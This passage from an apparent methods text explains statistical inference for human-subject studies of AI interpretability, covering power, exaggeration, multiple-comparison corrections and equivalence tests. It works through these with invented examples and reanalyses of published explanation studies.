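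Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees with Hoenig and Heisey that observed power is usually uninformative for a single test, but objects to citing their paper against every power calculation that uses observed effects. That objection doesn't help a researcher with one small study and a non-significant result.

### When the budget fixes the sample

Many researchers recruit as many people as they can afford. Ma and colleagues state that they had $2,000 and chose the number of data sets to fit that budget. Lakens considers this a legitimate reason for a sample size, as long as researchers also work out what they can learn from the sample. He recommends reporting the smallest difference that could be significant, the expected width of the confidence interval, and the differences the study could detect at several levels of power.

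A team with $200 that pays each participant $2 can recruit two groups of 50. If response times varied as much as they did in the crowd pilot, the standard error of the difference between the group means would be 2.9 seconds.

| What to report | Seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Smallest difference that could be significant | 5.8 |
| Expected 95% interval | estimate ± 5.8 |
| Difference with 80% power | 8.2 |
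| Difference with 90% power | 9.4 |
| Difference with 95% power | 10.5 |

If the team wants to detect differences of 3 seconds, it knows before spending any money that two separate groups won't work. It could switch to a within-subjects design, measure people's speed beforehand, or compare models that differ more.

The width of the confidence interval matters most in a study with only one condition, because there is no difference between conditions to detect. Qian and colleagues collected 200 answers about one decision tree. If accuracy is around 70% and the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 percentage points either side. The real uncertainty is greater because the answers come from only 50 people and four questions.

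Lakens also asks whether someone is likely to combine the results with those of similar studies later. A small study can contribute to such an analysis if its data are public and others use the same task and measures. The prospect of a combined analysis is a weak justification for a small study with its own model, questions and timing method, unless the team plans to repeat it.

A small study can still be useful to someone who has to make a decision anyway. If the true difference is 3 seconds, the $200 study has only an 18% chance of a significant result. But if a company must pick one of the two models and chooses the one with the lower average time in the study, it will pick the faster model about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

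## What a statistically significant difference supports

Suppose a study the size of the 2018 crowd pilot finds that people take 9 seconds longer with a linear model than with a decision tree. The standard error is 3.8 seconds, so the p-value is 0.018, and the researchers conclude that decision trees are easier to understand. That conclusion needs several premises in addition to the p-value.

### From a small p-value to "easier to understand"

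| Premise | How it can fail |
| --- | --- |
| The test's assumptions hold | The test counts each person's 16 answers as independent, which can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 40% |
| Only the model type differed | Everyone saw the linear model first, and practice made them faster with the tree |
| The researchers planned the comparison | They chose it after seeing which difference looked largest |
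| They did not select among results | They ran twelve tests and published the significant one |
| The study had enough power | Only an overestimate could reach significance |
| The measure reflects understanding | People guessed quickly, or found the right answer without following the model |

A very small p-value gives some protection against luck and multiple testing, but none against practice or a poor measure.

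*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) shows how a measure can fail. In the study, 796 people chose which of two models would better predict the prices of new Airbnb listings. Each person made ten choices, using bar charts of the features that mattered most to each model. Some people saw placebo charts with random values, and on one version of the data they chose correctly 60.2% of the time. With about 1,000 answers, the difference from the 50% expected from guessing would be highly significant in a standard test, even though the charts contained no information.

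Dinu and colleagues suspect that people picked the model with the smaller error on the example shown, which was the right choice for six of the ten items. On another version of the data, where this rule worked for only five items, accuracy with placebo charts was 49.5%. On the first version, accuracy with charts based on Shapley values was 69.5%, almost 20 points above guessing but only 9 points above the placebo charts, which are the fairer comparison.

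Ratings measure understanding even less directly. In the preregistered experiment by Truss and colleagues, adding a written explanation to a chart raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that people felt they understood more. The researchers call the outcome "perceived understanding" and acknowledge that their design did not measure people's mental models objectively.

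### Errors of size and sign

Low power makes a study likely to miss a true effect and distorts the effects the study does find. With a standard error of 3.8 seconds, an estimate has to be at least 7.4 seconds from zero to be significant. If the true difference is 3 seconds, every significant estimate therefore either is at least about 2.5 times the true difference or has the wrong sign.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure both problems. The **sign error rate** is the probability that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction. The **exaggeration ratio** is the average size of a significant estimate, ignoring its sign, divided by the true effect. Let $D$ be the true difference, $s$ the standard error and $\lambda = D/s$. If estimates follow a bell curve,

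$$\text{power} = \Phi(\lambda - 1.96) + \Phi(-\lambda - 1.96)$$

$$\text{sign error rate} = \frac{\Phi(-\lambda - 1.96)}{\text{power}}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve value falls below $x$. The two terms in the power formula are the chances of a significant result in the right and wrong directions. For a true difference of 3 seconds, they are 0.121 and 0.003, so power is about 12% and about 2% of significant results have the wrong sign. Researchers can find the exaggeration ratio by simulating many estimates and averaging the significant ones. Here it is 3.1.

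| True difference | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign, if significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 6% | 9.0 | 23% |
| 3 seconds | 12% | 3.1 | 2% |
| 5 seconds | 26% | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| 10 seconds | 75% | 1.2 | almost never |

If the true difference is 3 seconds, the estimates that reach significance average 9.3 seconds. A significant result of 9 seconds, like the one in the invented study, is therefore about what we would expect from a true difference of 3 seconds.

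At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of conversational guidance for AI explanations, planned for this level. The researchers calculated that they needed 318 people, 53 in each of six conditions, and they got 316 valid responses. But they assumed a "medium" effect by Cohen's convention. If the true effect were half that size, power would be only about 25%, and significant estimates would again be much too large.

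The assumed true effect has to come from outside the study. If the researchers in the invented study used their own estimate of 9 seconds, they would calculate a power of 66% and an exaggeration ratio of 1.2, and see little reason to worry. The decision-set experiments provide some outside information, since an extra line added about 1 second and an extra concept about 6 seconds.

Gelman and Carlin also advise against using the smallest effect of interest for this calculation, because it may be larger than any plausible effect. That threshold is still useful for planning a study, but deciding that only differences above 10 seconds matter doesn't make a true difference of 10 seconds more likely.

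Gelman and Carlin give the example of a study that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different points in their menstrual cycle (p = 0.035). Polls suggest that few people change their vote during a campaign, so they took 2 points as the largest plausible difference. If the true difference were 2 points, the study would have had 6% power, and a significant result would overstate it by a factor of 9.7 on average and have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

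When there is no good outside estimate of the effect of a new kind of explanation, Gelman and Carlin suggest trying a range of values. This shows readers how large the true effect would have to be for the result to be trustworthy. Readers can still disagree about the range, but they can see which values were tried.

Research on reading times, which also vary a lot between people and items, shows these problems in practice. Vasishth, Mertzen and colleagues tried to replicate two experiments on how quickly people read German verbs (*The statistical significance filter leads to overoptimistic expectations of replicability*, 2018). Each original experiment had 28 participants and 24 items. They chose these experiments because the theory behind them was well established and there was no particular reason to doubt the results.

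Seven attempts to replicate earlier results included 268 people in total. The original estimates were so uncertain that even non-significant replications were compatible with them. A larger sample generally gave a more precise estimate but a smaller effect, as we would expect if selecting for significance had favored overestimates. The original effects may still exist, but the original studies were poor guides to their size.

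### Twelve tests from one small study

Suppose a study compares three models on response time and accuracy. Three models make three pairs, so there are six comparisons. If the researchers analyse each one with two exclusion rules, they have twelve tests. With no true differences and $m$ independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^m$$

which is 46% for twelve tests. These tests are not independent, because the pairs share models and the two exclusion rules keep mostly the same answers. If both rules always gave the same result, and speed and accuracy were unrelated, the chance would be about 23%. The real figure is probably between the two, several times the 5% that readers expect.

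There are three common corrections:

- The Bonferroni threshold, 0.05/$m$, is 0.0042 for twelve tests.
- Holm's method sorts the p-values. It compares the smallest with 0.05/$m$, the next with 0.05/($m$ − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. It limits the risk of any false positive to 5%, like Bonferroni, but never finds fewer significant results.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and accepts the $k$ smallest.

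Bonferroni and Holm corrections suit a study in which a single false positive would be a serious problem, while false-discovery control suits a search through many outcomes in which a few false positives are acceptable. All three reduce power. A study with 80% power for one comparison has about 47% power for it after a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests.

Some researchers reject automatic correction for multiple comparisons. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of AI models' behaviour, reports 18 uncorrected tests. It argues that giving each result's effect size and standard error, with a note on what would make it confirmatory, is at least as honest as correcting. That is reasonable if readers treat the results as descriptions. But if the 18 tests were independent and there were no true effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05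 level would still be 60%.

The researchers disclosed that they also repeated two of the tests on a larger data set because the first results were borderline (p = 0.061 and 0.122). Testing once and then again after doubling the data can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%, and a correction based only on the number of hypotheses would not account for this increase.

No correction works if readers don't know how many analyses the researchers tried. Those analyses could include the 24 ways of preparing response times that Morís Fernández and Vadillo combined. Researchers can address this by preregistering the main comparison, measure and exclusion rule. In the study with three models, the researchers could name one pair of models and one measure as their main test and use the full 0.05 threshold for it.

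*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting framework for AI evaluations, based on a review of 52 papers, that includes preregistration. The framework leaves decisions made before an evaluation to separate preregistration systems, because published results often don't record those decisions.

Preregistration doesn't increase statistical power or improve a poor measure. It also can't cover every analysis because, as Gelman and Carlin point out, discovering unexpected patterns is an important part of data analysis. Researchers can still report such patterns if they label them as exploratory and test them on new participants.

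### Two studies from 2026

*INSIGHTS* compared examples chosen by a new method (77% accuracy) with examples chosen by an existing one (68%) and reported a "marginally" significant p-value of 0.08. Each of the 103 participants answered four questions.

The published intervals for the two groups match a calculation that treats all 412 answers as independent. A test with the same assumption would give a p-value of about 0.04, so the reported 0.08 probably comes from a more cautious test. A p-value of 0.08 implies a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% interval for the difference from about −1 to 19 points. Reporting this interval is much more informative than calling the difference "marginally" significant, because the interval includes both a slight disadvantage and a very useful improvement.

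The abstract says that participants who saw the new summaries showed "an enhanced understanding". Both groups did better than guessing, but the comparison between them doesn't establish that the new method is better. The discussion acknowledges that the overall improvement was not significant, but emphasises a 20% improvement on two harder questions. If that means 20 percentage points, the other two questions must have shown almost no improvement or a slight decline. Splitting four questions after seeing the results will nearly always make one half look better.

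Participants also rated the new explanations as more complete (p = 0.03) and the task as less demanding (p = 0.04). Neither result would remain significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction, even if these were the only two ratings. Controlling the false discovery rate would leave both significant in that case, but neither would be significant if the questionnaire's non-significant ratings were included.

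The other study found a much larger effect. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, tested two versions of a chatbot that answers questions about a model. They replaced the component that interprets questions and words the answers, but left the underlying explanations unchanged. Thirty people used both versions in random order.

Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 84.1% when "unable to answer" counted as wrong. The test statistic gives the improvement a 95% confidence interval of about 24 to 37 percentage points. The estimated improvement is almost ten standard errors from zero, so neither chance nor multiple testing could plausibly explain it, even with only 30 people.

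The paper reports 13 tests without correction, two of accuracy and eleven of usability ratings.

| Method | Significant results out of 13 |
| --- | --- |
| No correction | 11 |
| Bonferroni | 9 |
| Holm | 10 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 11 |

The main result doesn't depend on this choice, which affects only two ratings, for whether the chatbot's function was easy to detect (p = 0.0071) and whether information was easy to find (p = 0.0190).

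The paper also reports that people needed fewer turns and less time, but it tests neither difference. The published means and standard deviations are enough to check the number of turns, which fell from 12.4 to 10.0. The p-value would be about 0.03 even if people who took many turns with one version took few with the other, which would make the difference as uncertain as possible. For time, which fell from 7.4 to 5.8 minutes, the p-value would be 0.06 if people's two times were uncorrelated, but below 0.05 if their correlation were at least about 0.1, which is likely.

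The paper's title says the new component increases understanding. This relies on the weaker premise, that accuracy reflects understanding. Many questions asked for facts that the chatbot could supply directly, such as how many features the data had or what the model predicted for a patient. If the old version misread a question, people would get the answer wrong however well they understood the model. The result is strong evidence that people could get correct information more easily, but weaker evidence that they could predict or explain the model's behaviour without the chatbot.

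### "Significant here, not there" is not a difference

Researchers often find a significant effect in one group or condition and a non-significant one in another, and conclude that the effects differ. To support that conclusion, they have to test the difference itself. For two independent estimates $b_1$ and $b_2$ with standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, the test is

$$z = \frac{b_1 - b_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}$$

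Vasishth and colleagues imagine a reading study with an estimate of 77 milliseconds and a standard error of 30, which gives a p-value of 0.01. With the same standard error, an estimate of 40 milliseconds would give a p-value of 0.18. If these results came from two separate studies, the estimates would differ by 37 milliseconds, with a standard error of 42 and a p-value of 0.38. The two results are entirely compatible, even though only the first is clearly significant.

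In a similar comparison from the 2019 decision-set experiments, Lage and colleagues found that new concepts significantly increased response times but repeated terms did not. They wrote that repetitions seem to have "significantly less burden than new concepts", but did not test the difference. The table adds this test to the earlier comparison of the two effects.

| Seconds added (standard error) | Medicine | Recipe |
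| --- | --- | --- |
| One more concept | 6.04 (0.93) | 5.88 (0.70) |
| One more repetition | 1.90 (1.64) | 0.88 (1.20) |
| Difference | 4.1 (1.9) | 5.0 (1.4) |
| z | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| p-value | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

The difference is significant at the 0.05 level in both domains. Only the recipe result would pass the researchers' Bonferroni threshold, but the difference appeared in two separate groups of people, which makes the overall result more convincing than the medicine figures alone. These calculations assume that the published standard errors are right, and they may not be, because the experiments used very few decision sets.

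The result also depends on the units. With the same data, counting repetitions in pairs would double their coefficients and standard errors, and $z$ would fall to 0.7 for medicine and 1.6 for recipes, so neither difference would be significant.

A more meaningful comparison uses the full range in each experiment. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds in both domains, while going from two appearances of each term to five added about 6 seconds for medicine and 3 for recipes. The $z$ values are 3.0 and 4.6. Someone designing decision sets within those ranges has good reason to worry more about adding concepts than about repeating terms, but the results don't establish how many repetitions generally add as much time as one concept.

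### The dispute over the 0.05 threshold

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated how often published findings would be significant again, in the same direction, if researchers repeated the study with the same sample size. They inferred the spread of true effects in three fields from published results. They tested their predictions on 70 findings that researchers had tried to replicate. The predictions were slightly more accurate overall than those of prediction markets in which academics had traded on the outcomes.

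| Original p-value | Economics | Psychology | Social science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 19% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |

If true effects equalled their estimates, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 would be significant again half the time. The much lower figures come from low power and the exaggerated estimates it produces, and they don't mean that most such findings are false. In experimental economics, Vu and Faridani estimate a 16% chance that the true effect behind a p-value of 0.05 is close to zero. A successful replication reduces this to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%. These fields differ from interpretability research, but many interpretability studies are at least as small, so there is little reason to expect their borderline results to be more reliable.

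Some researchers would lower the threshold to 0.005. The table supports this, since findings that meet the stricter threshold replicate much more often. Vu and Faridani still do not recommend stricter thresholds, which could discard useful evidence, penalise fields that can't recruit large samples, and encourage researchers to search harder for an analysis that passes.

A stricter threshold also makes exaggeration worse unless studies use more people. In the invented study with a true difference of 3 seconds, power would fall from 12% to 2%, and the exaggeration ratio would rise from 3.1 to 4.0. A study with 80% power would need about 70% more people to keep it. In a within-subjects study with eight people, a permutation test could never give a p-value as low as 0.005.

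Another proposal is to choose a threshold for each study and justify it by how much harm a false positive and a false negative would do. If a company can switch between two equally accurate models for free, wrongly preferring one does little harm, and a threshold of 0.20 may be sensible. With 50 people per group and a true difference of 3 seconds, this would raise power from 18% to about 41%. A hospital replacing a familiar model might want a much lower threshold. But researchers rarely know how much harm each error would do, and they could choose a convenient threshold after seeing the p-value. A justified threshold is therefore much more convincing if it is preregistered, and readers for whom the errors have different consequences still need the exact p-value.

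*The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, a review of significance thresholds, argues that the main problem is how researchers use p-values, not the p-values themselves. On this view, researchers should report estimates, intervals and exact p-values without dividing results into significant and non-significant. Evidence from Vu and Faridani fits this view, since a result with a p-value of 0.05 is only 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to replicate than one with a p-value of 0.10.

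Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says he would not usually use his own error calculations, because they still summarise results by significance. Critics reply that people eventually have to decide whether to use a model, and that without an agreed rule researchers can describe any result favourably. Reporting intervals doesn't prevent selection either, because if journals publish only the studies whose intervals exclude zero, the published intervals will still be centred too far from zero.

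Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing which effects were plausible before the study, and combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution of plausible effects. Vasishth and colleagues prefer this approach because it focuses on the uncertainty of an estimate, and because with priors researchers can fit mixed-effects models with every random slope to small data sets. Dinu and colleagues analysed their experiment this way.

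The table applies three priors to the 9-second difference in the invented study. Each prior is a bell curve centred on zero, so it favours neither model.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Posterior mean | 95% interval | Probability that the tree is faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | 3.5 seconds | −1.2 to 8.1 | 93% |
| 5 seconds | 5.7 seconds | −0.2 to 11.6 | 97% |
| 20 seconds | 8.7 seconds | 1.4 to 16.0 | 99% |

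The narrower priors pull the estimate towards zero, which counteracts the exaggeration in a small study. All three analyses favour the tree, but the estimated advantage more than doubles from the narrowest prior to the widest. Critics of Bayesian analysis object that researchers could choose whichever prior gives the answer they want. Vasishth and colleagues would ideally use a "community of priors" representing different opinions about the subject. Researchers can also preregister their main prior and report the results under others, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

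## What a non-significant difference supports

When a study finds no significant difference between two models, researchers can conclude from the p-value only that the study did not detect a difference. They cannot conclude from it that the difference is too small to matter or that there is none.

Suppose two studies compare response times with a decision tree and a linear model. Both find an average difference of exactly zero, so both have a p-value of 1. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to +1 second in the first study and from −15 to +15 seconds in the second. A bank that cares about differences of 3 seconds or more can rule them out from the first study but not from the second, whose interval includes differences of up to 15 seconds in either direction.

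Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that no ordinary test can establish that a difference is exactly zero. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, argue that some true effect nearly always exists. For example, people are very unlikely to take the same time, to the millisecond, with two different models. It is more useful to ask whether the difference is too small to matter.

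Researchers often report a non-significant result as if it showed no effect. According to *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, 84% of the non-significant results in titles and 64% of those in abstracts were stated as claims of no effect. Fewer than 5% of the articles reviewed discussed effect sizes. Slack and colleagues likewise concluded from a non-significant result that neural networks are not locally interpretable.

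### Two one-sided tests

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the difference is large enough to matter, rather than that there is no difference. Researchers then check whether the data rule out a difference that large. The most common version is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* traces to the statisticians Schuirmann and Westlake.

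The researcher first chooses limits of $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. If $D$ is the observed difference and $SE$ its standard error, the two test statistics are

$$t_1 = \frac{D + \Delta}{SE} \qquad t_2 = \frac{\Delta - D}{SE}$$

A large $t_1$ rules out differences below $-\Delta$, and a large $t_2$ rules out differences above $+\Delta$. In a large sample, both must exceed 1.645, the cutoff for a one-sided test at 0.05.

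For example, suppose people take 1.2 seconds longer with the linear model, with a standard error of 0.9 seconds, and the limits are ±3 seconds. Then $t_1$ is 4.2/0.9 = 4.7 and $t_2$ is 1.8/0.9 = 2.0. The larger p-value is 0.023, so we can conclude that the difference is smaller than 3 seconds. In the invented study with the wide interval, the standard error is 7.7 seconds, so both statistics are only 0.39, with a p-value of 0.35.

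The 90% confidence interval gives the same result because it leaves 5% on each side. The test passes if the whole interval lies inside the limits. Here the interval runs from −0.3 to 2.7 seconds.

Equivalence limits can also be ratios. Drug regulators treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their geometric means lies between 0.80 and 1.25, a standard that Tomek and colleagues describe. These limits are equally far from zero on a log scale (±0.223). Suppose the geometric mean time is 42 seconds with a linear model and 40 with a tree, and the log of the ratio has a standard error of 0.08. The ratio is 1.05, with a 90% interval from 0.92 to 1.20, so the result meets the drug standard. But an upper limit of 1.25 would allow the linear model to take 10 seconds longer on a 40-second task. With limits of 0.90 and 1.11, the same data do not show equivalence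 (p = 0.24).

An equivalence test doesn't replace the usual test of a difference. *Interaction of guidance types and the Need for Cognitive Closure*, a study of online learning, lists the four possible combinations of results from the two tests. The table illustrates them with equivalence limits of ±3 seconds.

| 95% interval (seconds) | Significant difference? | Equivalent? | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
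| −1 to +1 | No | Yes | Any difference is too small to matter |
| +0.5 to +2.5 | Yes | Yes | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter |
| +4 to +12 | Yes | No | There is a difference, and it matters |
| −15 to +15 | No | No | The study can't tell |

### How to set the limits

Researchers should set the limits of an equivalence test at the smallest effect of interest before seeing the data, as Lakens (2017) recommends in *Equivalence Tests*. To choose that effect, Tomek and colleagues suggest asking which result would change what people do in practice. They accept that researchers will answer differently, and ask for a justification that readers can judge.

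In practice, many equivalence limits are wide or have no clear link to the size of difference that matters. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* treated versions of a test as equivalent if their response times differed by less than 0.6 standard deviations. At the standard deviation of the 2018 crowd pilot, that would be 8.8 seconds on a 31-second task. *Outer Limits* (2026), a study of content manipulation on Reddit, used limits of 0.5 standard deviations and stated that it had not set them in advance. A reader can still use such a result, but only after deciding whether half a standard deviation is negligible.

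Another approach derives the equivalence limits from the sample size. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* used the narrowest limits within which its sample could show equivalence at a chosen level of power. With two groups of 20 people and 80% power, this method gives limits of 0.93 standard deviations, or 13.5 seconds using the pilot's standard deviation. Smaller studies get wider limits, which is backwards if the aim is to show that a difference doesn't matter.

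*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) had people use an AI system with no explanations, placebo explanations or explanations they could act on. Errors could range from 0 to 8, and the equivalence test treated differences below 0.5 as too small to matter. The no-explanation and placebo groups passed this test (p = 0.036). The published statistics imply that actionable explanations reduced errors by only about 0.5 to 0.6 compared with placebo ones, which the study reported as a significant improvement. So the 0.5 limit seems strict on an 8-point scale, but it was almost as large as the study's main positive result.

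### Why small studies rarely pass

To pass, an estimate has to be precise as well as small. If there is truly no difference, two groups need

$$n = \frac{17.1\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

people each for an 80% chance of passing. The multiplier for detecting a difference of $\Delta$ was 15.7, so showing that a difference is below 3 seconds takes slightly more people than detecting one of 3 seconds. With the crowd pilot's spread, the numbers are 406 and 370 per group. If the true difference is 1 second instead of zero, the equivalence test needs about 660, because the estimate starts closer to one of the limits. A within-subjects design with a correlation of 0.8 would need only about 81 people in total if the true difference were zero.

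The pilot could not have shown equivalence with limits of ±3 seconds. Its 90% interval extends 6.3 seconds either side of the estimate, so it would have crossed those limits even if the two averages had been identical. The pilot's data would show equivalence only with limits of at least about ±7 seconds.

*Blur Effects on User Performance in Target-Pointing Tasks* (2026) reports 40 equivalence tests of whether a correction kept movement times the same however blurred the screen was. The researchers expected that it would, but none of the tests passed with limits of $d_z$ = 0.2, which they attributed to having few participants. With those limits, a study needs at least 70 people to have any chance of passing, and about 214 for 80% power. More trials per person would not have helped, because the limits are a fraction of the spread of people's differences, so reducing that spread also narrows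 the limits.

### Bayes factors, and intervals read against the limits

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Here, the first is that the difference is exactly zero, and the second is that it follows a bell-curve prior centred on zero, like those used earlier. The table shows how many times more probable the invented results are under the first hypothesis.

| Standard deviation of the bell curve | Interval −1 to +1 | Interval −15 to +15 |
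| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 seconds | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| 20 seconds | 39 | 2.8 |

The Bayes factor distinguishes an informative study from an uninformative one, which the p-value does not. But its size depends heavily on the bell curve assumed for the true difference, and an unrealistically wide curve makes almost any small estimate look like evidence for zero difference.

The Bayes factor also doesn't test whether a difference is small enough to ignore, as an equivalence test does. Suppose a huge study finds a difference of 0.5 seconds with a standard error of 0.1. With any of these three bell curves, the Bayes factor strongly favours a difference, even though 0.5 seconds is far below the bank's 3 seconds. A Bayesian can instead calculate the probability that the difference lies inside the limits. If all differences were equally plausible beforehand, that probability would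 be about 30% for the wide interval and over 99.9% for the narrow one.

For most small studies, the simplest approach is to report the confidence interval for the difference and compare it with the smallest effect of interest. Readers who would have chosen a different smallest effect can then draw their own conclusions, which they can't do from a verdict of "equivalent" or a single Bayes factor.

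### What overlapping error bars mean

Many papers show averages with error bars, and readers judge from the overlap whether two conditions differ. The meaning of the overlap depends on what the bars represent. If two separate groups each have a mean with a standard error of 2 seconds, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2}$ = 2.8 seconds, so the means must differ by at least 5.5 seconds for the difference to be significant.

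| Difference between means | Standard-error bars | 95% intervals | P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0 seconds | Just touch | Overlap | 0.16 |
| 5.5 seconds | Separate | Overlap | 0.05 |
| 7.8 seconds | Separate | Just touch | 0.006 |

If the standard-error bars of two groups overlap, the difference between the groups is not significant, but a gap between the bars doesn't guarantee that it is. A gap between 95% confidence intervals does mean that the difference is significant, though it can also be significant when the intervals overlap. Both rules hold for two separate groups of reasonable size, even if their standard errors differ. Neither rule can show that a difference is too small to matter.

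These rules don't work for paired data, because each bar includes the differences between people that the paired comparison removes. For the six invented participants in the first section, the standard-error bars would overlap, running from 28 to 38 seconds with the tree and from 35 to 49 with the linear model, but the interval for the difference, 3.3 to 14.7 seconds, excludes zero. A figure for a within-subjects study should therefore show the average difference with its own interval.

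### Did explanations slow inspectors down?

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues had people inspect images with the help of an AI's score. Half also saw a heatmap showing where the AI had found a possible problem. Factory workers and online participants without expertise looked for defects in 200 circuit boards, and radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on normal images and accuracy on faulty ones, by 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

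The researchers also compared decision times, using each person's median. For the online participants, these medians averaged 4.61 seconds without heatmaps and 4.50 with them (t = 0.584, p = 0.280). The researchers concluded that the improvement had not come with slower decisions. The means and t-values are enough to reconstruct approximate confidence intervals for all three groups.

| | People | Without heatmap | With heatmap | Difference (95% interval) |
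| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online participants | 288 | 4.61 s | 4.50 s | −0.11 (−0.48 to +0.26) |
| Factory workers | 48 | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | −0.13 (−0.98 to +0.72) |
| Radiologists | 113 | 10.71 s | 10.29 s | −0.42 (−2.54 to +1.70) |

The published p-value of 0.280 doesn't support the conclusion that heatmaps didn't make people slower, partly because it comes from a one-sided test in the wrong direction. Given these averages, the test checked whether heatmaps made people faster.

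The interval supports the claim much better. For the online participants, it excludes a slowdown of more than 0.26 seconds, or about 6%. The evidence is weaker for the experts, whose intervals include slowdowns of 14% for factory workers and 16% for radiologists.

Only a slowdown would be a problem here, so a single one-sided test against the upper limit, called a non-inferiority test, is enough. If a factory would accept at most 10% more time per image, the result is significant for the online participants (p = 0.001) but not for the factory workers (p = 0.07) or radiologists (p = 0.08). All three estimates favour heatmaps, so a serious slowdown seems unlikely, but only the largest group's data come close to ruling one out.

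Senoner and colleagues excluded people who ran out of time, who were probably among the slowest. Among the online participants, this removed 31 of 190 people with heatmaps and 26 of 198 without. Including them might move the estimate slightly towards a slowdown with heatmaps.

### "Comparable" response times with 18 students

*Choose, Don't Label* makes a similar claim with much less data. Its 18 participants, all computer-science students, showed a system which program they wanted by either answering multiple-choice questions or supplying the correct output for an example. Each student worked in three of four domains, so each domain had an average of 13.5 students. The paper reports that multiple-choice answers were significantly more accurate, "while maintaining comparable response times".

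| Domain | Multiple choice | Examples | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tables | 60.5 s | 98.8 s | −38.3 s |
| Nested data files | 59.9 s | 70.5 s | −10.6 s |
| Image editing | 45.5 s | 38.6 s | +6.9 s |
| Image search | 25.6 s | 21.2 s | +4.4 s |

Only the difference for tables was significant (p = 0.043). Its 95% interval runs from about −75 to −1 seconds, so multiple choice could save over a minute or hardly any time. The difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four domains.

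The paper doesn't give standard deviations or p-values for the other domains, so their intervals can't be calculated exactly. But a 95% interval for a non-significant difference must include zero, and it extends equally far on both sides of the estimate, so it must reach at least twice the estimate. The data are therefore compatible with slowdowns of 13.8 seconds (36%) for image editing and 8.8 seconds (42%) for image search, and possibly larger ones.

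These results don't show that response times are comparable. Even in the two image domains, where responses were an estimated 18% and 21% slower, the results would fail an equivalence test with limits of 10%. The gain in overall accuracy, from 64.1% to 88.5%, may well be worth a few extra seconds, and the paper could have argued that without claiming that the times were similar.

### An informative null with 3,800 participants

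Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants used a linear model to help them predict apartment prices in New York. The model used two features or eight, and participants saw either how it weighted them (a clear model) or only its predictions (a black box). Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model differed.

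In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. The 2021 conference version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports an average error of $132,000 for people who saw the clear two-feature model, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other conditions. Their error was about $103,000 smaller than the average of those conditions, with a 95% interval of roughly $87,000 to $120,000.

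The researchers also expected participants to follow the clear model with two features more closely than the black-box model with eight. Doing so would have helped, because the model was more accurate than people were. But participants' price estimates differed from the clear model's predictions by $155,000 on average, and from the black box's by $151,000 (p = 0.5).

The published averages and test statistics imply a standard error of about $7,000 for this comparison. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about $9,000 closer to the clear model to $19,000 further from it, which excludes an improvement of more than about 6%. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a difference of $50,000, so the estimate is far more precise than they required.

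Two more experiments included the comparison, one with prices scaled down to typical American levels. The third experiment also measured weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own first estimate towards the model's. The table gives approximate effect sizes as Cohen's $d$, based on the spread of participants' averages. Positive values mean people followed the clear model more closely.

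| Experiment and measure | People compared | d (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, distance from the prediction | 504 | −0.06 (−0.23 to +0.12) |
| 2, distance from the prediction | 301 | −0.06 (−0.28 to +0.17) |
| 3, distance from the prediction | 400 | +0.09 (−0.11 to +0.28) |
| 3, weight of advice | 400 | +0.13 (−0.07 to +0.32) |

All four intervals exclude a medium-sized benefit of 0.5. Averaging the three distance results, weighted by their precision, gives an interval of −0.12 to +0.10, which excludes even a benefit of 0.2. In the first two experiments, the same participants clearly simulated the two-feature model better, so carelessness can't explain why they didn't follow it more.

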